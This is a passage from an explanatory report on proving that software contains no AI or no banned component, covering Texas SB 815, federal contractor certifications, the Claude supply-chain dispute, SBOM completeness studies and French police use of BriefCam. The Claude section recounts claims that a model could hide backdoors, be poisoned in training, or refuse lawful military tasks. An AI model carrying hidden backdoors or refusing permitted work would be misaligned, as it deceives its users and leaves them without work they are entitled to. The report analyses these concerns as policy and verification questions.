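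Texas's SB 815, *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, applies to health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026. Under the Act, a company that reviews claims "may not use an automated decision system to make, wholly or partly," a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The Act defines such a system as any algorithm, with or without machine learning, that uses "data-based analytics" to make, suggest or recommend a decision. It defines an algorithm as a computerised set of steps for a given task. That would include PxDx, though Cigna could argue that matching codes is not analytics. The Act exempts administrative support and fraud detection.

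It is unclear whether a Texas insurer may use software that only recommends a denial. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred systems from suggesting or assisting with a denial. The final ban keeps only the verb "make", which suggests that recommendations are allowed if a person decides. But the word "partly" in the ban could still cover a recommendation that the person follows without thinking. The sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) adds to the uncertainty by describing a ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, which is weaker than the text of the Act.

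The Act lets the state's insurance commissioner "audit and inspect at any time" how a reviewer uses an automated decision system. A reviewer that denies having one might object that there is nothing to inspect. The Act's rule on denial letters could help. Each letter must now describe the screening criteria and review procedures and also give their source, whereas previously either the description or the source was enough. An inspector could compare the procedures described in a few hundred letters with the logs for the corresponding claims.

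Neither law is likely to apply to the use of nH Predict at issue in the Minnesota case. Federal Medicare law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and the court dismissed most of the patients' state-law claims for that reason. The contract claims survived because they depend on what UnitedHealth promised in its own documents.

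## US federal contracts: certifying that a banned component is absent

Companies that sell to the US government have for years signed statements that banned components are absent, mostly Chinese hardware. Signing one carries more risk than leaving a box empty on a New York layoff notice, because a contractor that knowingly lies can owe three times what the government lost. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's AI model Claude from its supply chain. Contractors then had to look for Claude in their own work and in software they had bought.

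### Huawei, ZTE and the "reasonable inquiry"

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and certain radio and surveillance equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019, agencies may not buy a product or service in which such equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they also may not hire a company that uses such equipment in its own systems, even if that use is unrelated to the federal work.

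A bidder makes one statement for each ban: whether it will provide covered equipment to the government, and whether it uses any. In the second statement, the bidder also says it has made a "reasonable inquiry". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines this as an inquiry designed to uncover information the company already has about who made or provided the equipment. The definition "excludes the need to include an internal or third-party audit".

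A manager can therefore sign honestly after checking purchase records and supplier emails, without anyone inspecting the network. Those records should reveal a router bought as a Huawei router, but they could easily miss relabelled equipment. Hikvision and Dahua have made cameras that other companies sold under their own brands, and the invoice may show only the other brand. An engineer could often identify the real maker from the camera's hardware address, since each manufacturer is assigned its own address ranges, but the rule doesn't require this check.

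After signing, a contractor that finds covered equipment during the contract, or hears about it from a subcontractor or anyone else, must report it within one business day, giving the supplier, brand and model number. Within ten more business days, it must explain what it is doing about the problem and how it will prevent another. Subcontractors take on the same reporting duty and the ban on supplying the equipment, but not the ban on using it, so the main contractor's statement that it "does not use" the equipment covers only its own systems.

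### What a false signature costs

The penalty comes from the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement material to such a claim. Violators owe triple damages plus, at 2025 rates, about $14,300 to $28,600 per claim. A contractor that sent 24 monthly invoices based on a false statement could owe roughly $340,000 to $690,000, plus any damages.

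"Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to read its own purchase records. But an honest mistake after a reasonable inquiry is not fraud. Another clause on contractors' business ethics, also in Part 52 of the regulation, requires companies with larger contracts to report credible evidence of their own violations.

The Act also rewards insiders who sue on the government's behalf, usually with between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it misrepresented the cybersecurity of products it sold to federal agencies, and the former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. New York's employers face nothing comparable when they say that automation played no part in a layoff. But a whistleblower can only report a banned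 component they know about, and if a supplier hid it, perhaps nobody at the contractor knows.

The rules also give a company some reason not to search thoroughly for banned equipment. If a voluntary audit found any, the company would have one day to report it and could not later claim ignorance. A signed statement is therefore good evidence that nobody at the company has noticed a banned component, but weaker evidence that none is present.

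### Orders to stop using Claude

The Anthropic dispute began with a use restriction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. (Anthropic couldn't have verified compliance with its own restriction. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no direct view of how the Department used the model.)

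Contractors then faced several orders of different scope:

- On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.
- On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One designation excluded it from procurements for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The other applied to what the Department's notice, which Anthropic (2026) quotes in its petition for review, calls "covered procurements".
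- A few days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, or by about the start of September. The memo extended the prohibition to all contracts with defence companies, current and future.

The differences in scope affect what a contractor has to check. Suppose an aircraft maker's personnel office used Claude to draft job advertisements. That would have violated Hegseth's announcement, but probably not the designation for national security systems, because the rules for the law behind it exclude equipment acquired "incidental to a contract". To comply with the narrower designation, the company would need to know not only whether it used Claude, but what each employee used it for.

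A preliminary injunction blocked the announcement and the first designation before the end of March, but the second designation stayed in force. MeriTalk reported in April that this designation barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

### Finding Claude in someone else's product

The court's summary of the removal memo mentions neither a certificate for contractors to sign nor a method for finding Claude. A contractor that sells the Navy repair-scheduling software, for example, could start by listing its Anthropic accounts and invoices, searching its code for calls to Claude, and checking its network logs for connections to Anthropic's servers.

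Those checks would miss some ordinary arrangements. Companies can reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, so the traffic goes to Amazon and the charge may be one line of a long bill. Or the scheduling software may send repair notes to a translation service that uses Claude on its own servers. The contractor's logs would then show only the translation company, and the contractor would have to ask that company whether it uses Claude. That company might have to ask a supplier of its own. If Anthropic sees as little of other platforms' customers as it does of the Department, it could not provide a list of every product that relies on its model.

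Asking suppliers replaces one unverified statement with many. If a contractor has 200 software suppliers, and each is independently 99% likely to be free of Claude, the chance that all of them are is only

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

A component list could narrow the search to suppliers whose products call an outside model, provided the list includes remote services.

Certifying that Claude did not help write the code is even harder. The California court notes that contractors supply products "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees". Such a product may not contain a model, and the finished program may show no sign that Claude wrote part of it. Evidence of whether the contractor's engineers used Claude to perform the contract would be in account logs and the history of changes to the code.

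### The August and September rulings

The government justified the designation partly by claiming that it could not rule out hidden functions. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Department would be running a "black box" that could contain backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Department more generally, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

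Anthropic replied that Claude has no backdoor or remote kill switch, which is also a claim of absence. The evidence for this was fairly good for deployed models. Anthropic stated in a declaration, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Department's systems. The Department and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" future versions in training. Tests on sample prompts can't rule that out, because a hidden behaviour might appear only on an input that nobody tried. This is true of any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models.

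On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second by two votes to one. The two courts were applying different laws:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
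| Hostile intent | Necessary: the law targets covert acts, not open bargaining over terms | Unnecessary |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Department acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Department considered any | A complete break was reasonable |

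Lin also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted in principle the government's argument that courts owe it deference on national security, but she found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. She stressed that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

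The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, and it did not find that Anthropic had bad motives. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to grant. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse some lawful tasks fits the definition. The majority gave the kill-switch claim little weight because Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and the Department can't keep using an old one for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

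Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean subversive, deceptive acts because it appears in the Act beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

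The majority's reason for allowing a complete break also concerns verification. It accepted that Hegseth could avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor. Under a total ban, the Department doesn't have to judge whether each use is dangerous, but contractors still have to find the uses, and they arguably have more to find because harmless ones now count too.

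### What applies to contractors now

The designation under the 2018 Act still applies, so contractors should keep Claude out of the defence procurements it covers. Lin's ruling removed the ban on all business with Anthropic, for which the government conceded it had no legal basis, so a defence contractor may use Claude for unrelated commercial work. Reuters reports that she also blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using the company's products. The status of the removal memo is less clear, since it went beyond national security systems to all defence contracts and followed both designations.

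In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. This would make compliance easier to prove, because a company can more easily show that it has no Claude accounts than that none of its 3,000 employees with accounts used one on a defence project.

The law could change soon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

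### Attestations about software and AI

From 2024, federal agencies also collected a standard form on which a senior official of the software producer attested that the company followed secure development practices. These included protecting the systems used to build the software, checking for vulnerabilities and, as far as feasible, recording where the company's own and third-party code came from. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the general requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for the form.

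The signed form would have been weak evidence that a product contains no machine learning. The form doesn't cover models, so a company could follow every practice on it and still ship a neural network. The records of origin would be more useful than the signature, because an auditor could check them for models and for code that calls one.

Federal terms on AI itself are more direct but have gaps. An OMB memorandum of April 2025 on buying AI encourages agencies to consider asking vendors to disclose AI in work where the agency would not expect it. But the memorandum does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, where a contractor may well have a model without having thought about it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, proposed a clause that would require contractors to disclose the AI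 systems they use to perform a contract and to use only American ones. Under such a disclosure duty, a contractor that disclosed nothing would in effect be stating that it used no AI, though the agency would still need some way to test that statement.

### How would a supplier recognise a Chinese model?

The next ban may cover Chinese open-weight models as a class, meaning models whose learned parameters anyone can download. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs say that American companies have adopted the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, and that removing them later would take years. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and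 the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

A supplier that downloaded a model under its original name only needs to check its records. But developers routinely train an open model further and release the result under a new name, much as other companies sell Hikvision's cameras under their own brands. In March 2026, a user of Cursor's new coding model noticed an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and the company then confirmed that it had built on Kimi. Before that, a contractor that used Cursor could have made a reasonable inquiry into its own records and found no sign of a Chinese model.

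If the supplier has the model's file, it can compare the parameters with those of known Chinese models. Further training usually changes most parameters only slightly, so a derived model tends to match its parent far more closely than independently trained models match each other. If the supplier only rents access to the model over the internet, it has to rely on the vendor's word or on clues in the model's behaviour.

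The comparison can't detect distillation, even when the file is available. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, so the new model can gain much of the other's ability without copying any of its parameters. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of distillation, because models also learn from web pages that contain other models' answers.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a version of Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Comparing parameters would show that the resulting model is related to Llama. A ban on models released by a Chinese company would cover it, but a ban on models built from Chinese parameters might not. Before asking vendors to certify anything, the government would have to decide which of these it means, and whether distillation, or training on another model's answers, counts. It could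 then require vendors to name the model they started from and the models whose answers they trained on, and to keep the training records for an auditor to check.

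## Software bills of materials and their extension to AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. A contractor that has to keep Claude out of its products could ask every supplier for one, as could a city office that wants evidence for a vendor's claim that its product contains no AI. A trained model on the list would refute that claim, but the absence of one is weak evidence unless the list is complete.

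Most programs consist largely of code that other people wrote, and SBOMs grew out of the need to keep track of it. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026), of the two main formats, SPDX appeared in 2011 to record software licences and CycloneDX in 2018 to find known security flaws. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, shows why security became the main concern. It was in a logging library included in more than ten million software projects. Companies with good SBOMs could search them for the library's name instead of having to search their systems.

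### Making the list

A supplier can make an SBOM from the source code, during the build, or from the finished program.

SBOMs generated from source code rely on the package manager, a tool that downloads other people's code. The programmer lists the packages she wants in a manifest. The package manager selects exact versions of these packages and of the packages they depend on (transitive dependencies), and records them in a lockfile. The SBOM tool then reads both files. *sbom-unifier* (2026) notes that source SBOMs are widely used. They tend to miss anything that did not come through the package manager, such as a model file that a developer downloaded and put in a folder.

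A tool that runs during the build, when a compiler and other software turn source code into a runnable program, records the components that go into that program. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), the US Commerce Department's original baseline, recommends this method where possible, because a compiler may use a slightly different version of a component from the one in the source files. But a build-time list omits anything added later, and some programs download their machine learning model the first time they start.

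When the source code for old software is gone, the only option is to search the finished program for traces of known components. This can find components that the other methods missed, but it may not detect a library that the vendor wrote itself, or renamed and altered.

SBOMs can have large gaps. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 Docker Hub images, which are ready-to-run packages of a program and everything it needs. Of these images, 51% had at least one package installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed 30–70% of these manual installations. One remedy is to monitor the program as it runs. The system built in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) records each model as the program loads it. This record is good evidence about that run, but the program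 could load a different model in a later one.

### The 2026 minimum elements

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries replaced NTIA's baseline with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, including its author, its date, the tool that made it, and whether the tool ran before, during or after the build. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, place in the dependency tree, hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) and the method used to compute the hash.

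None of the 17 fields records whether a component is a model. A reader has to infer this from the component's name, producer or identifier, which is easy for a well-known library and hard for a file called "rules_v7.bin".

It is also unclear whether an SBOM has to list model files. CISA says it should include all components and their transitive dependencies, and mentions AI systems as a kind of component, but adds that an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". A supplier could fairly leave out a file of learned parameters on that basis. The library that loads the file is certainly code and should be listed, so libraries are the better thing to look for.

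CISA's rule on missing information is more helpful. A supplier that leaves a field empty should state whether it doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. If a vendor says it is withholding the name of a component's producer, the auditor at least knows which component to ask about first.

CISA and its partners write that the minimum elements for an SBOM "do not create new requirements", so a US agency that wants an SBOM generally has to ask for one in its contract. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2027 as the date when this becomes mandatory. But Annex I of the Act requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least" the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could legally leave out a model two levels down.

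### The G7's list for AI

Ordinary SBOMs have no good place to record a training dataset or a model's history, so CycloneDX added fields for them in June 2023, and SPDX did so with version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group with more than 90 contributors chose the SPDX fields. The group considered 103 candidates and kept 36. It made only a few of them compulsory because it thought suppliers would be more likely to adopt a short list.

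In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published its own minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". These come on top of the ordinary ones, in seven clusters:

| Cluster | What it describes | What would reveal a model |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The list: author, date, tool, signature | Nothing |
| System level properties | The whole system: components, data flow, intended use | Models among the components, or links to outside services |
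| Models | Name, version, file hash, architecture, training, licence | Any entry |
| Dataset properties | Origin, content and sensitivity of the data | A dataset for training or fine-tuning |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware that the system needs to run | Machine-learning frameworks, specialised AI chips |
| Security properties | Safeguards, certificates, known weaknesses | Safeguards specific to AI, such as prompt filters |
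| Key performance indicators | Security metrics, uptime, speed | Tests of a model's robustness |

If a supplier filled all this in honestly, there would be little left to find out. For instance, the entry on a model's lineage covers the models that the developer fine-tuned or distilled it from, which a US agency would need to know to enforce a ban on Chinese models.

Suppliers fill in an SBOM for AI when they already accept that they sell AI. A vendor that claims to sell ordinary software will send an ordinary SBOM, which breaks no rule because the G7's elements are "not mandatory". A buyer can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of an SBOM for AI about whether the software contains AI.

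A buyer could still use the clusters by asking every vendor to complete the one on models and write "none" if the software contains none. The answer would be unchecked, but more precise than "no AI". The G7's examples of models include decision trees, clustering and nearest-neighbour methods, so a vendor could not easily claim later that it thought the question was only about chatbots.

### A component list for the benefits office

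Suppose the city benefits office asks its vendor for an SBOM of the housing-allowance system and gets a list that includes these entries:

| Entry | Kind | What the office can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Django 5.2 | Framework | Ordinary web software |
| psycopg 3.2 | Library | The program reads a database, which could hold anything |
| NumPy 2.3 | Library | Arithmetic on large tables, common in machine learning and elsewhere |
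| scikit-learn 1.7 | Library | The program could train a model or run one |
| ONNX Runtime 1.22 | Library | The program can run trained models, and the library has few other uses |
| arrears-risk.onnx | Machine-learning model | A trained model is in the product |
| Fraud-score service | Outside service | Another firm supplies a score, perhaps from a model |

The model file is almost conclusive evidence against the vendor's claim, even if nobody ever used it. The libraries are only reason to investigate further, because they contain no model and a programmer may have installed scikit-learn for one minor function or never used it. Still, a vendor that ships ONNX Runtime in a product it says contains no AI should be able to explain what it is for.

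The fraud-score entry would appear only if somebody thought to add it. CycloneDX can list services, which its *Specification Overview* describes as external APIs that the software may call, along with their addresses and the direction of data flow. But a program can contact the fraud firm through the same general-purpose web library it uses for its other requests, so a tool that reads only lockfiles would find the library and miss the firm.

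Some kinds of machine learning would leave no entry at all:

- The office's frozen scorecard from 2014 is a table of points in the database. The list shows the library that reads the database, but the points are data, and most suppliers wouldn't think of them as a component.
- A subcontractor may run a model on its own computers and send the office a file of scores every night. The program opens a file, as it does for a hundred other reasons, and calls no outside service.
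- A developer may have trained a decision tree and converted it into ordinary "if" statements. The result is part of the vendor's own code and needs no machine-learning library.

SBOMs are better at revealing a neural network, which usually needs a large and recognisable library to run.

### When a missing entry means absence

Let $C$ be the set of components in the product and $L$ the set on the list. An auditor wants to reason that if a component $x$ is not on the list, it is not in the product. That works for every $x$ exactly when the list covers the whole product:

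$$\big(x \notin L \Rightarrow x \notin C \ \text{ for all } x\big) \iff C \subseteq L$$

So the auditor also needs the list's author to declare that it is complete, since otherwise nobody has claimed that $C \subseteq L$. Somebody else then needs to check the declaration, since it is also a statement from the vendor. If either the declaration or the check is missing, the list shows only what its author chose or happened to include.

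In 2021, NTIA wrote that a complete or mostly complete graph of dependencies is necessary to "prove the negative" that a component is not on a network. It also told readers to presume that the data were incomplete unless the author explicitly stated otherwise. The rule that replaced this one in 2026 deals with unknown and withheld information but contains no such presumption. This seems worse for anyone who wants to prove that a component is absent.

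Both formats let the author of an inventory mark its gaps. CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* lists labels for complete, partial and unknown inventories, and finer labels for cases such as a list that includes only the vendor's own components or only third-party open-source ones. It also has a separate label for "not specified". According to MetaCPAN, a Perl documentation library, "unknown" usually means that the author made an effort but the result was inconclusive. In version 2 of SPDX, the author writes NONE to state that a component has no further dependencies, and NOASSERTION to avoid saying either way. The difference is important to an auditor, although both look like an empty branch in a diagram.

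Even "complete" in CycloneDX means only that no further components, services or dependencies are known to exist. That resembles the contractor's "reasonable inquiry" into Huawei equipment. Some marks may not reflect a person's judgment. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes AI component lists and enters NOASSERTION by default when it can't work out a licence.

Neither the CycloneDX standard nor the 2026 baseline provides a way to check that a list is complete. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, the official text of CycloneDX, defines no mechanism for enforcing accuracy or completeness. CISA puts completeness checks out of scope and suggests that recipients use tools such as binary analysis to detect unlisted components. (TechInformed makes the same criticism in the headline of *sbom guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.) The new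 digital signature field doesn't help much. A valid signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since, but the vendor may have signed an incomplete list.

### How much real lists leave out

Recent measurements do not support CISA's claim that SBOM technology has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to "expect SBOM data to be accurate".

Prado and colleagues ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub, all with at least 1,000 stars. They reinstalled each project to get a fresh lockfile, and then measured what share of the packages in it each tool reported. They also corrected for differences in naming, so that a tool lost no marks for calling a package by an alias. The averages per project were:

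| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because development dependencies, the packages needed to build or test a program but not to run it, were left out. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to describe what runs, but Syft did not do so consistently in other kinds of project, and Trivy made errors when excluding them.

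Whether a software bill of materials includes development dependencies matters a great deal when the claim is that software contains no machine learning. If a vendor fits a scorecard with a training library and ships only the points, the library is a development dependency, and a list without such dependencies omits the one entry that might have shown where the points came from. Prado and colleagues argue that lists of development components and deployed components are both worth having for security, and an auditor looking for machine learning has even more reason to want both.

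The most worrying result is that, without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an SBOM with no components, so a search of it for machine-learning libraries would find none. Without a lockfile, cdxgen did better on JavaScript because it installed the packages itself, but on Rust it covered only 3.2%. Its remaining errors with lockfiles were partly due to a rule that skips folders with names such as "examples", "docs" and "tests". A developer could put a model's code in such a folder without meaning to hide it.

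Machine learning is usually written in Python rather than either of these languages, and SBOM tools are not much more accurate for Python. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools against a Python dataset with known contents. They were moderately accurate at detecting packages and generally poor at reporting package details. GitHub's tool, which did comparatively well, got the version right 66.6% of the time. Another tool, ScanCode, scored 0% on detecting packages because it uses a different definition of what an SBOM should cover. *Software Dark Matter* cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application.

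Lists made specifically for AI have a different weakness. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each they generated an AI bill of materials with an open-source tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation. The tool also computes a completeness score out of 100:

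$$\text{score} = P \sum_{i=1}^{5} W_i \, \frac{\text{fields present in category } i}{\text{fields in category } i}$$

Here $W_i$ is the weight of a category and $P$ a penalty for missing important fields. The mean was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The averages by category show where the points went:

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
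| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component data | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

That adds up to about 57, and the penalty accounts for the rest. The score is generous because the required fields are things like the format's name and a serial number, which the tool can fill in itself. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that was more than a placeholder. Datasets appeared in 39% of the lists. The field for training information was empty in every list, which may be partly because of the tool, since Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method affects which fields appear.

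The study measures how well people document known models, so it can't show how often a bill of materials would expose a hidden one. It suggests that a buyer who finds a model listed will often learn little about how the developer trained it.

The developer's own records are a better source. The AIGen tool reads them from MLflow, which logs training runs, and uses a language model to fill in what the logs don't contain. In a small test on eight projects, Pepe and colleagues rated 91% of 124 fields as good or perfect. Fields taken directly from the logs were rated highest, and the language model occasionally invented information. An auditor with access to such logs may not need the bill of materials, since the logs record the training.

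### The defenders' reply

People who work on SBOMs could fairly object that the lists were never meant to pass this test. NTIA called the identification of known vulnerabilities the primary security use of an SBOM, and the G7's working group likewise describes its list as a way to track vulnerabilities and reduce cybersecurity risk. An imperfect list is well worth having for that purpose. If it covers 90% of a product's components, a security team can expect to catch roughly 90% of the flawed ones, compared with the very few it might catch without a list. NTIA therefore argued that "starting today is better than waiting for perfection" and asked readers to tolerate honest errors.

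A vendor usually wants to know about dangerous flaws in its own product, so it has reason to make its SBOM accurate. But a vendor that has falsely promised "no AI" has reason to omit the model, and most SBOM tools rely on the project's own files without verifying them. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes research in which attackers could manipulate an SBOM by exploiting the way tools read those files.

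This reply is right about the purpose of the lists, but it doesn't fully excuse their omissions. In CISA's own example of a good SBOM, the reader can conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them because the component isn't listed. This inference from a missing entry fails for the same reasons when the list is incomplete. Wrongly ruling out a flawed library is as serious for a hospital as wrongly ruling out a model is for an auditor.

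The benefits office could get much better evidence by writing a few terms into its contract:

- one list from the build, and a second that includes the tools used in development;
- an entry for every outside service and every regular file of scores or predictions;
- a declaration of completeness for each part of the list, with unknown and withheld items marked as such;
- a hash for every file in the installation, including files that contain only data.

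If the list includes file hashes, a technician could compute the hash of each file on the office's server and compare it with the one listed. If 4,000 files match and six don't, the technician would need to open only those six. A match shows only that a file is the one the vendor listed, so the office should also ask in plain words where the numbers in the database came from.

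## BriefCam in France: a forbidden function that was installed but supposedly unused

A component list can show that a product contains a model, but not whether anyone has run it. In France, some police computers had software with a facial recognition function that officers had no legal right to use, and the dispute was about whether they had used it. The interior ministry said that, with one exception, they hadn't.

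The software, BriefCam, comes from an Israeli company that Canon has owned since 2018. French police have used it since 2015, and the gendarmerie, a military force that polices small towns and the countryside, since 2018. It condenses hours of recorded video into a few minutes by showing everything that moved. Investigators can also filter the video for details such as a white van or a person with a rucksack. This is useful when there is a lot of footage, as after riots in June 2023, when gendarmes collected about 26,000 hours in a single town. The filters also rely on AI, and French law allows them in criminal investigations under certain conditions. The ministry's claim therefore covered only facial recognition. It was also weaker than a claim that a model is switched off, because BriefCam came with facial recognition switched on.

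### From a news report to a formal notice

On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose published *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*, based on internal documents. The police had never declared BriefCam to CNIL, the French data protection authority, and in late 2020 one police official wrote that "it seems preferable not to talk about it". A police source told Disclose that officers actively used the facial recognition, without oversight or a judicial order. BriefCam's European sales director said the company had "very little information on how our tool is used", so the vendor could not establish whether the police had used facial recognition.

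CNIL opened an investigation, and the minister ordered a separate one by the ministry's own inspectors. BriefCam logs what users do but by default deletes entries after 365 days. The last column of this table gives the oldest month that a log with this default setting would still have covered on each date.

| Date | Event | Log goes back to |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2023 | Disclose publishes its report | November 2022 |
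| 17 November 2023 | The minister announces an inquiry, and the gendarmerie suspends BriefCam | November 2022 |
| 6 December 2023 | CNIL sends the ministry a questionnaire | December 2022 |
| February 2024 | The inspectors deliver their report | February 2023 |
| March 2024 | The ministry answers CNIL, and the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence unit loses its BriefCam equipment | March 2023 |
| 15 and 21 May 2024 | CNIL visits the Paris judicial police and then the gendarmerie unit | May 2023 |
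| 15 November 2024 | CNIL issues a formal notice to the ministry | November 2023 |

CNIL's formal notice, *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), reports that CNIL's inspectors could observe nothing at the gendarmerie unit because its equipment had been uninstalled two months earlier. The ministry later explained that the gendarmerie had removed the software while it waited for a firmer legal basis. The removal need not have been an attempt to hide anything, but a log left on the unit's machine would have covered the summer of 2023, the only period when the unit admitted using facial recognition. The notice mentions no copy of the disks or of the log.

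### What the gendarmerie unit said

The unit told CNIL that BriefCam had added facial recognition in an update, without a request from the ministry. Gendarmes had used it once, during the 2023 riots. The unit said that in practice the function was closer to matching people by appearance, because it worked less well than the face search in the national criminal records database and accepted even photos taken from behind.

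The ministry's inspectors describe the function differently in *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024). A user loads up to 500 photos, and the software turns each face into a list of numbers based on features such as the distance between the eyes and the width of the nose. It does the same for faces in the video and compares them, which is biometric identification regardless of its accuracy. Each match gets one to three stars, and one star generally means the software could not extract the facial features. This may explain the unit's impression, since a photo taken from behind has no face to measure.

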